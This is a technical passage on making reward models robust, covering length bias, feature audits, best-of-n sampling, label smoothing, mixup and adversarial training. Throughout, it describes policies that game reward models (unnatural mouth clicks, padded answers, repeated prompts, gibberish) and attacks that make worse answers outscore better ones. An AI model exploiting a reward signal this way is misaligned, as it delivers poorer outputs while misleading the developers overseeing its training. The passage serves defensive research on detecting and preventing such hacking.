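| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |

The older model rewarded padding, and all four newer ones penalised it. The Allen Institute's model did little better than guessing when the correct answer was long. Some penalty is reasonable, since people tend to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, but this one led the models to score wrong answers above right ones.

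Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the older and newer models also differ in their base models and much of their training. A stronger test would be to measure the same reward model before and after training on the curated data.

If the labels always favour the shorter response, the correction can easily overshoot. With a step size of 0.5, a length bonus of 1.5 points disappears at the fifth pair. It becomes a penalty of about 3 points after 50 pairs and about 5.5 after 500. The penalty grows more and more slowly but never stops growing, for the same reason that score gaps have no limit.

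The direction of a length bias can also depend on how a developer measures it. Across the varied answers in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, Skywork's model built on Llama 3.1 8B still gave higher scores to longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.27. The longer answers may be better, or may belong to prompts that need more words. A developer who saw only this correlation might conclude that the model favoured length and train it to penalise length even more, although it already penalised padding in mathematics.

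### Testing on data from other sources

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset reveals memorisation, but not a quirk shared by the whole dataset. The test set therefore needs at least some examples from other sources, labelled by other people.

Public benchmarks are a partial substitute. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from human prompts that no earlier benchmark had used, and leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark is also harder by design, with four answers to choose from instead of two. But scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models Malik and colleagues had trained, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

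RewardBench 2 also tests for excessive score gaps, using prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the margin between the two groups should be larger than the spread within the correct group. If "red" scores 5, "green" 2 and a wrong answer 1, the order is right, but the 3-point gap between the two correct answers is larger than the 1-point gap between "green" and the wrong answer. Training a policy on such scores would teach it to say "red" every time.

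Any accuracy figure also has a sampling error. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 60% measured on 100 pairs is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and on 1,000 pairs by about 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. If a developer has only 1,000 labels, holding back 200 for testing gives a margin of nearly 7 points, and holding back more leaves less to train on.

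Testing on the same pairs before and after fine-tuning measures the change in accuracy more precisely for a given number of labels, because pairs whose result did not change add no noise to the difference. Suppose fine-tuning breaks 60 correct rankings out of 1,000 and repairs 30 wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the decline is probably real. If the developer had used a different set of 1,000 pairs for each measurement, the margin would have been about 4 points and the decline would have been inconclusive.

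These margins account only for random sampling error. A million test pairs from a single speaker would give a very precise figure for that speaker but would not show how the reward model scores anyone else.

### Auditing features that should not have changed

A corrective set aimed at one bias can alter others, so a developer should also check how the reward model's scores depend on features that nobody meant to change. A good way to do this is to score counterfactual pairs, like those used to measure skew and miscalibration, before and after fine-tuning and look for shifts. The features might include pitch, accent and recording quality for an emotion classifier, or length, formatting, hedging and people's names for a language model.

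Such an audit can find serious problems in models that do well on general benchmarks. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to one of two identical wrong answers. A well-calibrated reward model should score the hedged version higher, since the answer is wrong. On mathematics questions, Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B did so only 0.7% of the time.

The audit should also cover tasks other than the one in the labelled set. In the hiring experiment, the bias had spread to film recommendations, which a test limited to jobs would not have detected.

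Checking many features produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold and none has changed, the chance of at least one apparent shift is 64%. The developer can use a second set of pairs to confirm or rule out each apparent shift before using labels to correct it.

### Choosing the best of n

Accuracy on fixed pairs does little to predict what outputs a policy will produce when it is optimized for high scores. Best-of-n sampling approximates that optimization without training a policy. The developer draws n outputs for each prompt, selects the one with the highest reward model score, and has an independent judge rate it. The average reward always rises as n grows. If the judge's rating stops rising or falls, the reward model is selecting for something other than quality.

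The KL divergence between the selected outputs and ordinary samples measures how strong this selection is. Let u be the share of the policy's possible outputs that a given output outscores. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the divergence, provided that no two outputs tie:

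$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84. For n = 64 it is 3.17, so four times as many samples add only 1.3. Reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-n is therefore a test that takes little compute and can reveal errors that appear under mild optimisation, but it can miss errors that would emerge in a long policy training run.

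The judge must not share the reward model's errors, as emotion2vec may have shared those of the speech reward model. Even a judge without the bias can be misleading when the unwanted feature is correlated with quality. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, the judge's ratings rose with the unwanted feature because the answers containing it really were better.

A developer should therefore also count the audited features in the selected outputs at each value of n. A steady rise in a feature is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the reward model favours that feature. Hahm and colleagues saw the same rise with reward models that slightly penalised the feature, because the policy's better answers happened to contain it. Pairs that differ only in that feature can show whether the reward model or the policy's outputs caused the rise.

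Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model chose the best of 16 answers. The scores predicted the results of full policy training much less well. Even among reward models whose base model and training prompts matched the policy's, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Before relying on a corrected reward model, a developer therefore needs at least one short training run with the actual policy and prompts, with the results judged by people or by a model that played no part in the reward.

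## Label smoothing against overconfidence

Unless annotators disagree, the usual losses keep falling as the gap between the preferred answer's score and the other's widens, so a reward model fine-tuned on a small dataset can become far too confident. Label smoothing counters this without extra labels by training the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for the preferred answer.

### Smoothed emotion labels

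Wang and colleagues smooth their emotion labels because listeners often find an emotion ambiguous, while a label names only one. An ordinary label gives the named class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Smoothing replaces these values with

$$y'_k = (1-\epsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is the original value for class k, K is the number of classes and ε sets the strength. RRPO uses five emotions and ε = 0.1. For a recording labelled happy, the target for "happy" is 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92, and each of the other four emotions gets 0.02.

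The classifier computes a number called a logit for each emotion and converts the logits into probabilities. The loss is lowest when these probabilities match the targets, which happens when the logit for "happy" exceeds each of the others by ln(0.92/0.02) = ln 46, or about 3.83.

Smoothing also changes the reward, because Wang and colleagues reward the policy with the negative of the same regularised loss. If the classifier rates some speech 92% happy and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other labels, the smoothed part of the reward is −0.39. At 99.9% happy it falls to −0.66, so the policy gains nothing from pushing the classifier towards certainty. But 0.92 is only a target for the training recordings, so the classifier can still be nearly certain about synthetic speech unlike any of them.

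### Smoothed preference pairs

*GRAM* smooths the labels "A" and "B" that its reward model predicts. Suppose people preferred A. Let Δ be the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B", so that the model's probability for "A" is $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Smoothing gives "A" a target of 1 − ε and "B" a target of ε:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

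Because $\log\sigma(-\Delta) = \log\sigma(\Delta) - \Delta$, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\,\Delta$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty proportional to the gap. The derivative is $\epsilon - 1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, which equals zero at

$$\Delta^{*} = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

For ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.20, where the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.33 at that gap, compared with 0.41 at a gap of 1 and 1.00 at a gap of 10. Smoothing at this strength has the same effect as having 10 of every 100 annotators disagree with the label on every pair.

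The algebra also holds for a reward model that scores each response separately, with Δ as the difference between the two scores. GRAM's model takes both responses as input together, so its Δ is not a difference between two fixed scores.

Smoothing only slightly weakens the initial push from a wrong label. If a model correctly scores one output 3 points above another and an annotator reverses the label, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Smoothing helps more later, when it stops the gap in favour of the worse output from growing past 2.20.

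### The same ε at different strengths

The same ε = 0.1 produces different targets in the two papers. Wang and colleagues spread ε over all the classes, including the labelled one, whereas *GRAM* gives it only to the other classes.

| Definition | Two classes | Best gap | Five classes | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.95 and 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.92 and 0.02 | 3.83 |
| *GRAM* | 0.90 and 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.90 and 0.025 | 3.58 |

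For preference pairs, a developer who wants GRAM's strength under the definition in RRPO has to set ε to 0.2.

### How much smoothing helped GRAM

RRPO's results cannot isolate the effect of smoothing because Wang and colleagues report no result for fine-tuning without it. *GRAM* compares models with and without smoothing. The table shows accuracy for models trained only on preference labels, without GRAM's first stage on unlabelled responses. The training data comes from Unified-Feedback, and the other two benchmarks test generalisation. HHH covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

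| Base model | Smoothing | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| | Yes | 67.9% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| | Yes | 66.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |

The effects are small, and they are mixed on the 8B model, whose HHH average fell because accuracy on helpfulness dropped from 83.9% to 80.2%. RewardBench has about 3,000 examples, so each figure has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and a gain of 0.7 points could be due to chance.

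These models may also have used a weaker kind of smoothing. *GRAM* elsewhere labels the same 3B results "vanilla" label smoothing and compares them with results from its own version, which divides the probability only between the answers "A" and "B". Vanilla smoothing usually spreads ε over every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the wrong answer would get a target of about one in a million, and the loss would be lowest at a logit gap of nearly 14 between "A" and "B", which would hardly restrain the model. The 3B results on RewardBench fit this explanation.

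| | No smoothing | Vanilla | Between "A" and "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the first stage | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| With the first stage | 82.1% | 82.5% | 83.6% |

Smoothing between the two answers added about 1.5 points whether or not the model had gone through the first stage. The first stage added more than 3 points.

Smoothing had a clearer effect on policy training. GPT-4 judged that a policy trained against the unsmoothed 8B reward model beat a baseline system 6.75% of the time, compared with 8.82% for a policy trained against the smoothed model. The length-corrected rates were 5.80% and 7.94%. A reward model can become more useful for training a policy even if its accuracy barely changes.

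The best value of ε depended on the test. On RewardBench, accuracy for the 8B version of GRAM peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1 and was lower at 0.01. For data like the training set, the paper describes accuracy as rising up to ε = 0.1 but also as peaking at 71.9% at about 0.01. These descriptions conflict, and the second is more plausible because the main results give 70.4% at 0.1. Above 0.1, accuracy fell on both tests. The researchers chose 0.1 using the same benchmarks they report results on, so those results may slightly overstate GRAM's accuracy.

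### Clear and ambiguous examples

Uniform smoothing gives every recording labelled "happy" the same target, whether the speaker is plainly happy or listeners are divided between "happy" and "surprised". It also gives "sad" the same probability as "surprised".

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much this uniformity hurts. For each of 3,113 sentence pairs, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli fine-tuned a classifier on majority labels, on smoothed labels at five strengths, and on the vote shares. The table gives the KL divergence between people's votes and the model's probabilities on new pairs, where lower is better.

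| Training labels | Third of items with most agreement | Third with least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Smoothing improved the match on contested items but worsened it on clear ones. It also did not make the model's uncertainty a better guide to which items were contested. The correlation between that uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.49 with majority labels, 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.64 with vote shares. Accuracy was about the same throughout, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

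Vote shares need several annotators per item, though far fewer than 100. Three annotators gave 81% of the full improvement in KL divergence but only 51% of the improvement in correlation, while twenty gave 94% and 89% respectively. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment does not show when a developer should label more items instead of adding annotators.

### Vote shares and margins for preference pairs

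*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared vote shares with majority labels in reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B. When the models were trained on about 20,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, vote shares gave 79.4% accuracy on RewardBench and majority labels gave 77.7%. With about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, vote shares did worse on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but better on a second benchmark.

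The MultiPref models performed similarly when choosing the best of several answers. But in full policy training, the policy trained against the majority-label model soon deteriorated through reward hacking. Fang and colleagues do not report this for the vote-share model. They measured the deterioration with another reward model, which is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

When two answers get similar shares of the vote, they may be about equally good, or people may strongly disagree about them. Fang and colleagues therefore train a model to predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. Pairwise votes alone cannot determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted votes unchanged. To fix the scale, they add rough labels that rate individual answers as good, normal or bad. This raised RewardBench accuracy on the MultiPref data to between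 78.4% and 82.1%. However, the rough labels came from another reward model or from language-model judges, and could carry their biases.

A developer can also use agreement to set a margin, m, which the loss subtracts from the score gap. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model judge each pair ten times and set

$$m = \frac{|a - n/2|}{n/2}$$

where a is the number of judgements for one of the answers and n is the total. A ten-to-zero vote gives a margin of 1, six to four gives 0.2, and an even split gives 0. On 150 test pairs, they compared the reward model's predictions with three annotators' estimates of how many people in ten would prefer each answer. For prompts with several good answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63. For prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

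A margin alone does not limit the reward gap. With GRAM's definition of label smoothing and ε = 0.1, the best gap for a pair with ten annotators differs between the methods.

| Training target | Ten of ten agree | Six of ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | No limit | No limit |
| Majority label with margin | No limit | No limit |
| Smoothed majority label | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Smoothed majority label with margin | 3.20 | 2.40 |
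| Vote shares | No limit | 0.41 |
| Smoothed vote shares | 2.20 | 0.32 |

Only the combinations that include smoothing limit every gap and also allow for disagreement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) provides some evidence for combining softened labels with margins, which it tested on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. Margins alone helped little on these pairs because the gaps were already large, but the combination was particularly effective.

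In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) avoid numerical ratings by asking which of two preferences is stronger. They use the model's current gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. They tested this in Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss could explode during training because the margins had no upper limit, so they had to cap the margins.

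### Weighting labels by suspected bias

Disagreement among annotators cannot reveal a bias they all share. Horter and colleagues address this with their reliability factor β, which is lower for labels that a language model flags as possibly affected by cognitive bias. In their larger test, which had three biased labels for every correct one, the policy trained this way answered correctly 67.6% of the time. Policies trained with the same β for every label were correct about 2% of the time, whether β was 0.1 or 1. Reducing confidence in all labels equally did not help because the biased labels still outweighed the correct ones.

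The benefit depended on how well the language model detected each bias. For the 21 types of bias it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, close to chance, the gain was at most 1 point.

A low β also loses its protective effect if training continues for long. Because β multiplies the score gap, the gap for a label with β = 0.1 must be ten times as large to reach the same probability as for a fully trusted label with β = 1. At a gap of 5, the low-β label's gradient on the scores is more than five times as large as the fully trusted label's. Multiplying the whole loss by β instead would keep the gradient at a tenth of the fully trusted label's for every gap.

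### Lower confidence in the same features

Smoothing can shrink a reward model's scores without changing what they depend on. For example, a model might give a weight of 1.0 to correctness and 1.5 to apologies. If smoothing halves both weights, a wrong answer with an apology still scores higher (0.75) than a correct answer without one (0.5). A policy trained against these scores would still learn to apologise, but more slowly, as it would under a stronger KL penalty.

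In some conditions, smoothing can favour a misleading feature. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove this for linear models when one feature hardly varies within each class and another varies more. For example, every happy recording in a small set might contain the same faint hum, while the vocal cues to happiness vary in strength. Without smoothing, a model can give the vocal cues so much weight that even weak ones produce a large gap between the class scores. With smoothing, gaps that are too large also raise the loss, so the model can do better by relying on the hum, because it can produce the best gap every time and the varying vocal cues cannot.

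Chidambaram and Ge also trained image classifiers on pictures of aeroplanes and cars in which the value of one corner pixel revealed the class. On test pictures without this clue, error was high at every strength of smoothing, including zero, but lower with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Smoothing therefore failed to correct the reliance on the pixel but did not necessarily cause it. A small neural network gave similar results on handwritten digits with a different background colour for each class. These models were far simpler than a pretrained reward model, which may already represent the useful features well.

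*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, which also keeps them finite. According to its analysis, this should make the network learn features at a more even pace, so that learning one feature is less likely to prevent it from learning the others.

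## Mixup and adversarial training against fragile judgements

Label smoothing limits how confident a reward model becomes, but not how abruptly its score can change between two similar outputs. Wang and colleagues observed that a policy trained against the unregularised speech reward model learned to add unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (bursts of air, as in "p"). These raised its reward but made the speech sound worse. Mixup and adversarial training both aim to stop the score from jumping when an output changes in ways no person would notice or care about. Mixup trains the model on blends of two examples, while adversarial training uses examples altered in whatever direction most damages the model's prediction.

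### Ordinary mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, make each new training example from two existing ones. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the inputs, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels written as probabilities, the blend is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\rho)\,x_i + \rho\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = (1-\rho)\,y_i + \rho\,y_j$$

Here ρ is the partner's share of the blend, drawn at random for each pair from a distribution controlled by α. When α is small, nearly all of a blend usually comes from one example, and when α is 1, every share is equally likely.

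Suppose a classifier receives a single number for each recording, and its training set has a sad recording at 0 and a happy one at 1. Ordinary training constrains the classifier only at these two points. The probability of "happy" could stay near 0 up to 0.98 and jump to nearly 1 at 0.99, so a policy could collect almost the whole reward by changing a recording's number by 0.01. Mixup adds points in between, such as one at 0.3 with a target of 30% happy and one at 0.6 with a target of 60%. The best fit is then a straight line, and a change of 0.01 raises the probability by one percentage point. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues confirmed on small photographs that networks trained with mixup had smaller gradients between training examples, so their predictions changed more slowly there.

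Mixup also makes wrong labels harder to memorise, because the network must fit the blends that contain them as well. When the researchers replaced 20% of the photographs' labels with random ones, a network trained without mixup memorised nearly all the wrong labels and ended with a test error of 16.6%. With mixup, the final test error was 6.4%, and the network's predictions still differed from 86% of the wrong labels. But these errors were random, and if annotators mislabel every recording with a sharp breath in the same way, the blends repeat the mistake.

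Too much blending causes underfitting, especially in small networks. On a dataset of spoken commands, mixup cut a larger network's error from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised a smaller network's error from 10.3% to 11.3%.

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2020) shows that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus penalties on how steeply the output changes with the input and how sharply it curves. For a logistic regression model that already classifies its training examples correctly, the paper proves that lowering this approximate loss also limits the damage from small worst-case changes to the input. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé et al., 2020) shows that mixup also has the effect of label smoothing. RRPO's three regularisers therefore partly overlap.

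### Energy-adaptive mixup in RRPO

Ordinary mixup had reached speech emotion recognition by 2020, when *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting* (2020) applied it to spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time. RRPO's energy-adaptive version adds only part of one recording to another, and sets the label by how strong and how long the added part is. For each recording in a training batch, the method does the following:

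1. Choose another recording at random as the partner.
2. Pick a random length, up to half the first recording, and cut a segment of that length from a random place in each. If the partner is shorter than the chosen length, use the partner's length.
3. Measure the mean energy of the two segments, $E_i$ and $E_j$, and draw a random energy ratio r in decibels. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.
4. Set a target energy of $E'_j = E_i / 10^{r/10}$ and multiply the partner's segment by $\sqrt{E'_j/E_j}$ to reach it.
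5. Add the scaled segment to the first recording, at the place where the first segment was cut.
6. Calculate the partner's share of the label from the relative energy and length.

A companion paper with the same lead author, *Multi-Loss Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), gives the share as

$$\rho = \frac{E'_j}{E_i + E'_j}\cdot\frac{l_{\text{mix}}}{l_i}$$

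where $l_{\text{mix}}$ is the length of the segment and $l_i$ is the length of the first recording.

For example, a happy recording of 200 frames might be mixed with a sad one using segments of 80 frames. If the happy segment has a mean energy of 1.0, the sad one has 0.4, and the ratio is 10 decibels, the sad segment's target energy is 1.0/10 = 0.1, so the method multiplies that segment by √(0.1/0.4) = 0.5. The sad segment then supplies 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, of the energy in the mixed section, which covers 40% of the recording, so ρ = 0.091 × 0.4 = 0.036.

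The loss is a weighted sum of the label-smoothed losses for the two emotions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}}(\hat{y}, \text{happy}) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}}(\hat{y}, \text{sad})$$

where ŷ is the model's prediction for the mixed recording. Here the weights are 0.964 and 0.036. With RRPO's smoothing, this is the same as training towards 88.7% happy, 5.3% sad and 2% for each of the other three emotions.

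The companion paper draws the ratio from the range −5 to 10 decibels. At −5 decibels, the sad segment is the stronger one, and its share in the example rises to 0.30. The segment covers at most half the recording, so its share never exceeds 0.38 and the first emotion always has the larger share. If partners are long enough, the segment's share averages only about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the smaller contributor in ordinary mixup with α = 1.

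Wang, Geng and colleagues add sound waves together, so a listener would hear both voices, while RRPO adds acoustic features inside the reward model. RRPO defines "energy" as the mean square of the feature values, so a 10-decibel energy ratio need not match a 10-decibel difference in loudness.

Wang, Geng and colleagues tested the method in emotion classifiers built on two pretrained speech models, using 5,531 English recordings. They compared it with an earlier mixup method that bases the label on length alone.

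| Pretrained model | No mixing | Share from length only | Share from energy and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 75.83% | 76.22% | 76.31% |
| WavLM | 77.12% | 77.58% | 77.63% |

Mixing raised accuracy by about half a point, of which the energy term contributed less than 0.1 points. When frames were combined more simply, using energy and length instead of length alone added 0.8 points for HuBERT and 0.3 for WavLM. An accuracy near 77% on this many recordings has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so these gains are weak evidence for weighting by energy. The tests also measured emotion recognition, and no policy was being optimised against the classifier.

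### Adversarial training on the embedding

RRPO's encoder turns the mixed features into an embedding, h, from which the model predicts the emotion. Wang and colleagues calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to h, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. They scale this gradient to length one and take a step of size $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\delta = \epsilon_{\text{adv}}\,\frac{\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}}{\lVert \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}} \rVert_2}, \qquad h_{\text{adv}} = h + \delta$$

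The model predicts the emotion again from $h_{\text{adv}}$, which gives a second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, where α now weights the second loss. RRPO sets both $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ and α to 0.5.

A small example without mixup or label smoothing shows the effect. Suppose a model has two emotions and a two-number embedding, and its happy logit exceeds the sad one by $1.2h_1 + 1.6h_2$. For a happy recording with the embedding (1.0, 0.5), the gap is 2.0 and the loss is 0.13. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is (−0.143, −0.191). Its length is 0.238, so scaling it to length one gives (−0.6, −0.8). A step of 0.5 in that direction moves the embedding to (0.7, 0.1). The gap falls to 1.0 and the loss rises to 0.31, for a total of 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.28.

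Without the scaling, the step would barely test a confident model, because the model's loss is nearly flat and its gradient tiny. The scaled step is the same size for every recording, but its size relative to the embedding depends on the embedding's length. A step of 0.5 is 50% of the length of an embedding of length 1, but only 2.5% for one of length 20.

In this linear case, the step always lowers the gap by 0.5 times the length of the weight vector. If a faint click shifts the embedding by only 0.2, a gap of 2 requires a weight of 10, and the adversarial step then lowers the gap by 5. A cue that shifts the embedding by 4 requires a weight of only 0.5 for the same gap, and the step lowers it by 0.25. Adversarial training therefore discourages reliance on faint cues but hardly affects reliance on prominent ones, even those unrelated to emotion.

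Wang and colleagues perturb the embedding instead of the audio because they want to target how the model represents emotion rather than low-level acoustic detail. Perturbing the input would also be difficult because the original version of this reward model reads discrete speech tokens, which cannot change by tiny amounts. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), whose method RRPO adapts, perturbs word embeddings for the same reason, since words are also discrete. The drawback is that the perturbed embedding may not correspond to any real recording, so the model may learn to resist changes that a policy could never make.

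The adversarial loss also lowers the policy's reward, from −0.13 to −0.28 in the two-emotion example. Speech that only just counts as happy gets less reward because the adversarial step can change its classification to "sad".

### Blending and perturbing text

Averaging two written answers word by word produces nonsense, and an average of their embeddings may not correspond to any answer. Mixed images are easier to interpret. *MergeMix* (2025) uses them in ranked pairs and treats the mixing ratio as the strength of preference. When strong vision-language models scored these pairs, the scores rose consistently with the ratio.

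For text, *Limited Preference Data?* compresses each answer's embedding to 16 numbers, adds noise to them, and keeps the original preference, so it never blends labels.

The compression turned out to be essential. Other ways of expanding the dialogue data eightfold gave much lower scores.

| Source of the extra data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.43 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.46 |
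| Embeddings sampled from a normal distribution | 0.94 |
| Noise added to compressed embeddings | 2.20 |

The amount of noise also mattered. With a fourfold expansion, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 at 0.001 and 1.51 at 1. Too little noise adds hardly any variety, while too much can produce unrealistic embeddings and reverse which answer in the pair is better.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested adversarial training more directly. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on ordinary preference data and then attacked them. For each of 100 prompts, a search program repeatedly edited each of three rejected answers until it outscored the preferred one or 512 steps had passed. The attacks used typing errors and word changes, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients,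 or natural-looking word swaps suggested by another language model. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and counted how often the score rose.

The method closest to RRPO's makes a small random change to the embeddings of all the tokens, then takes one gradient step on them. Other methods train on edited text and penalise the model if an edited answer scores higher than the original.

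| Training | Typing errors and word changes | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-looking swaps | Unrelated sentence raises score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 63.3% |
| Typing errors and word changes | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% | 63.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
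| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.2% | 62.7% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

The first four columns of numbers show how often the attacks succeeded, so lower is better. The combined version leaves out paraphrases but includes training on gradient-guided swaps. Embedding perturbation gave only slight protection, but it slowed attacks. The average attack with typing errors and word changes took 148 steps instead of 98, and 276 with the combined training. Embedding perturbation also did not reliably protect against inserted sentences, which raised the score about 4% of the time when the perturbation was weaker or stronger than the one in the table.

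The combined training also produced slightly better policies. Tamber and colleagues trained policies against 8-billion-parameter reward models and had a language model compare the results. It preferred the policy from the adversarially trained reward model about 46% of the time and the policy from the ordinary one 39% to 43% of the time, and the rest were ties. The first policy also drifted less from its starting point. Even the strongest version of the training gave a better policy, although it slightly raised the reward model's loss on held-out pairs. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from embedding perturbation, because the training combined all four methods.

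More preference data does not reliably provide the same protection. Tamber and colleagues attacked the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million curated pairs. Attacks using typing errors and word changes succeeded 57% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter version and 84% against the 8-billion-parameter one.

A developer who tests robustness with a weak attack, such as a short search for edits, may think a model is much safer than it is. In tests on a search model from the same study, adversarial training seemed to reduce the success rate of such edits from 72% to 9%. When the researchers searched longer and more widely for edits, they succeeded 78% of the time against the trained model.

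### Finding the large changes a policy can make

A policy does not have to stay close to any training example. It can write a completely different answer, which neither a small step in embedding space nor a few swapped words will reproduce. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore train an adversarial policy to find the failures. It earns reward for responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly:

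$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_{\text{target}} - c\,R_{\text{second}}$$

The weight c is usually greater than 1, so the adversary's reward is highest for responses that the second model scores low. The adversary receives this reward only if the target model scores the response above a typical answer to the same prompt. Otherwise, its reward is much lower.

The method found different faults in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the adversarial response was worse than an ordinary one in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. An attack that replaced words with synonyms succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases.

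Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data, each paired with an ordinary response and labelled the worse of the two, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After they repeated this process once, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as before. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

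These pairs need no human labels, so they are an attractive addition to a small corrective set, but adding many more than 1,000 made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the adversarial responses were not very diverse. The process also took three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Because it depends on disagreement between two reward models, it misses any fault they share, such as a bias inherited from the same teacher.

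A developer who has examples of a fault may do better to edit the reward model directly than to train it further. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of such examples to find several directions inside the reward model that are associated with reward hacking, and removes them from the scoring head. In tests on eight reward models, this improved robustness more than the fine-tuning methods it was compared with.

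### When a small change should matter

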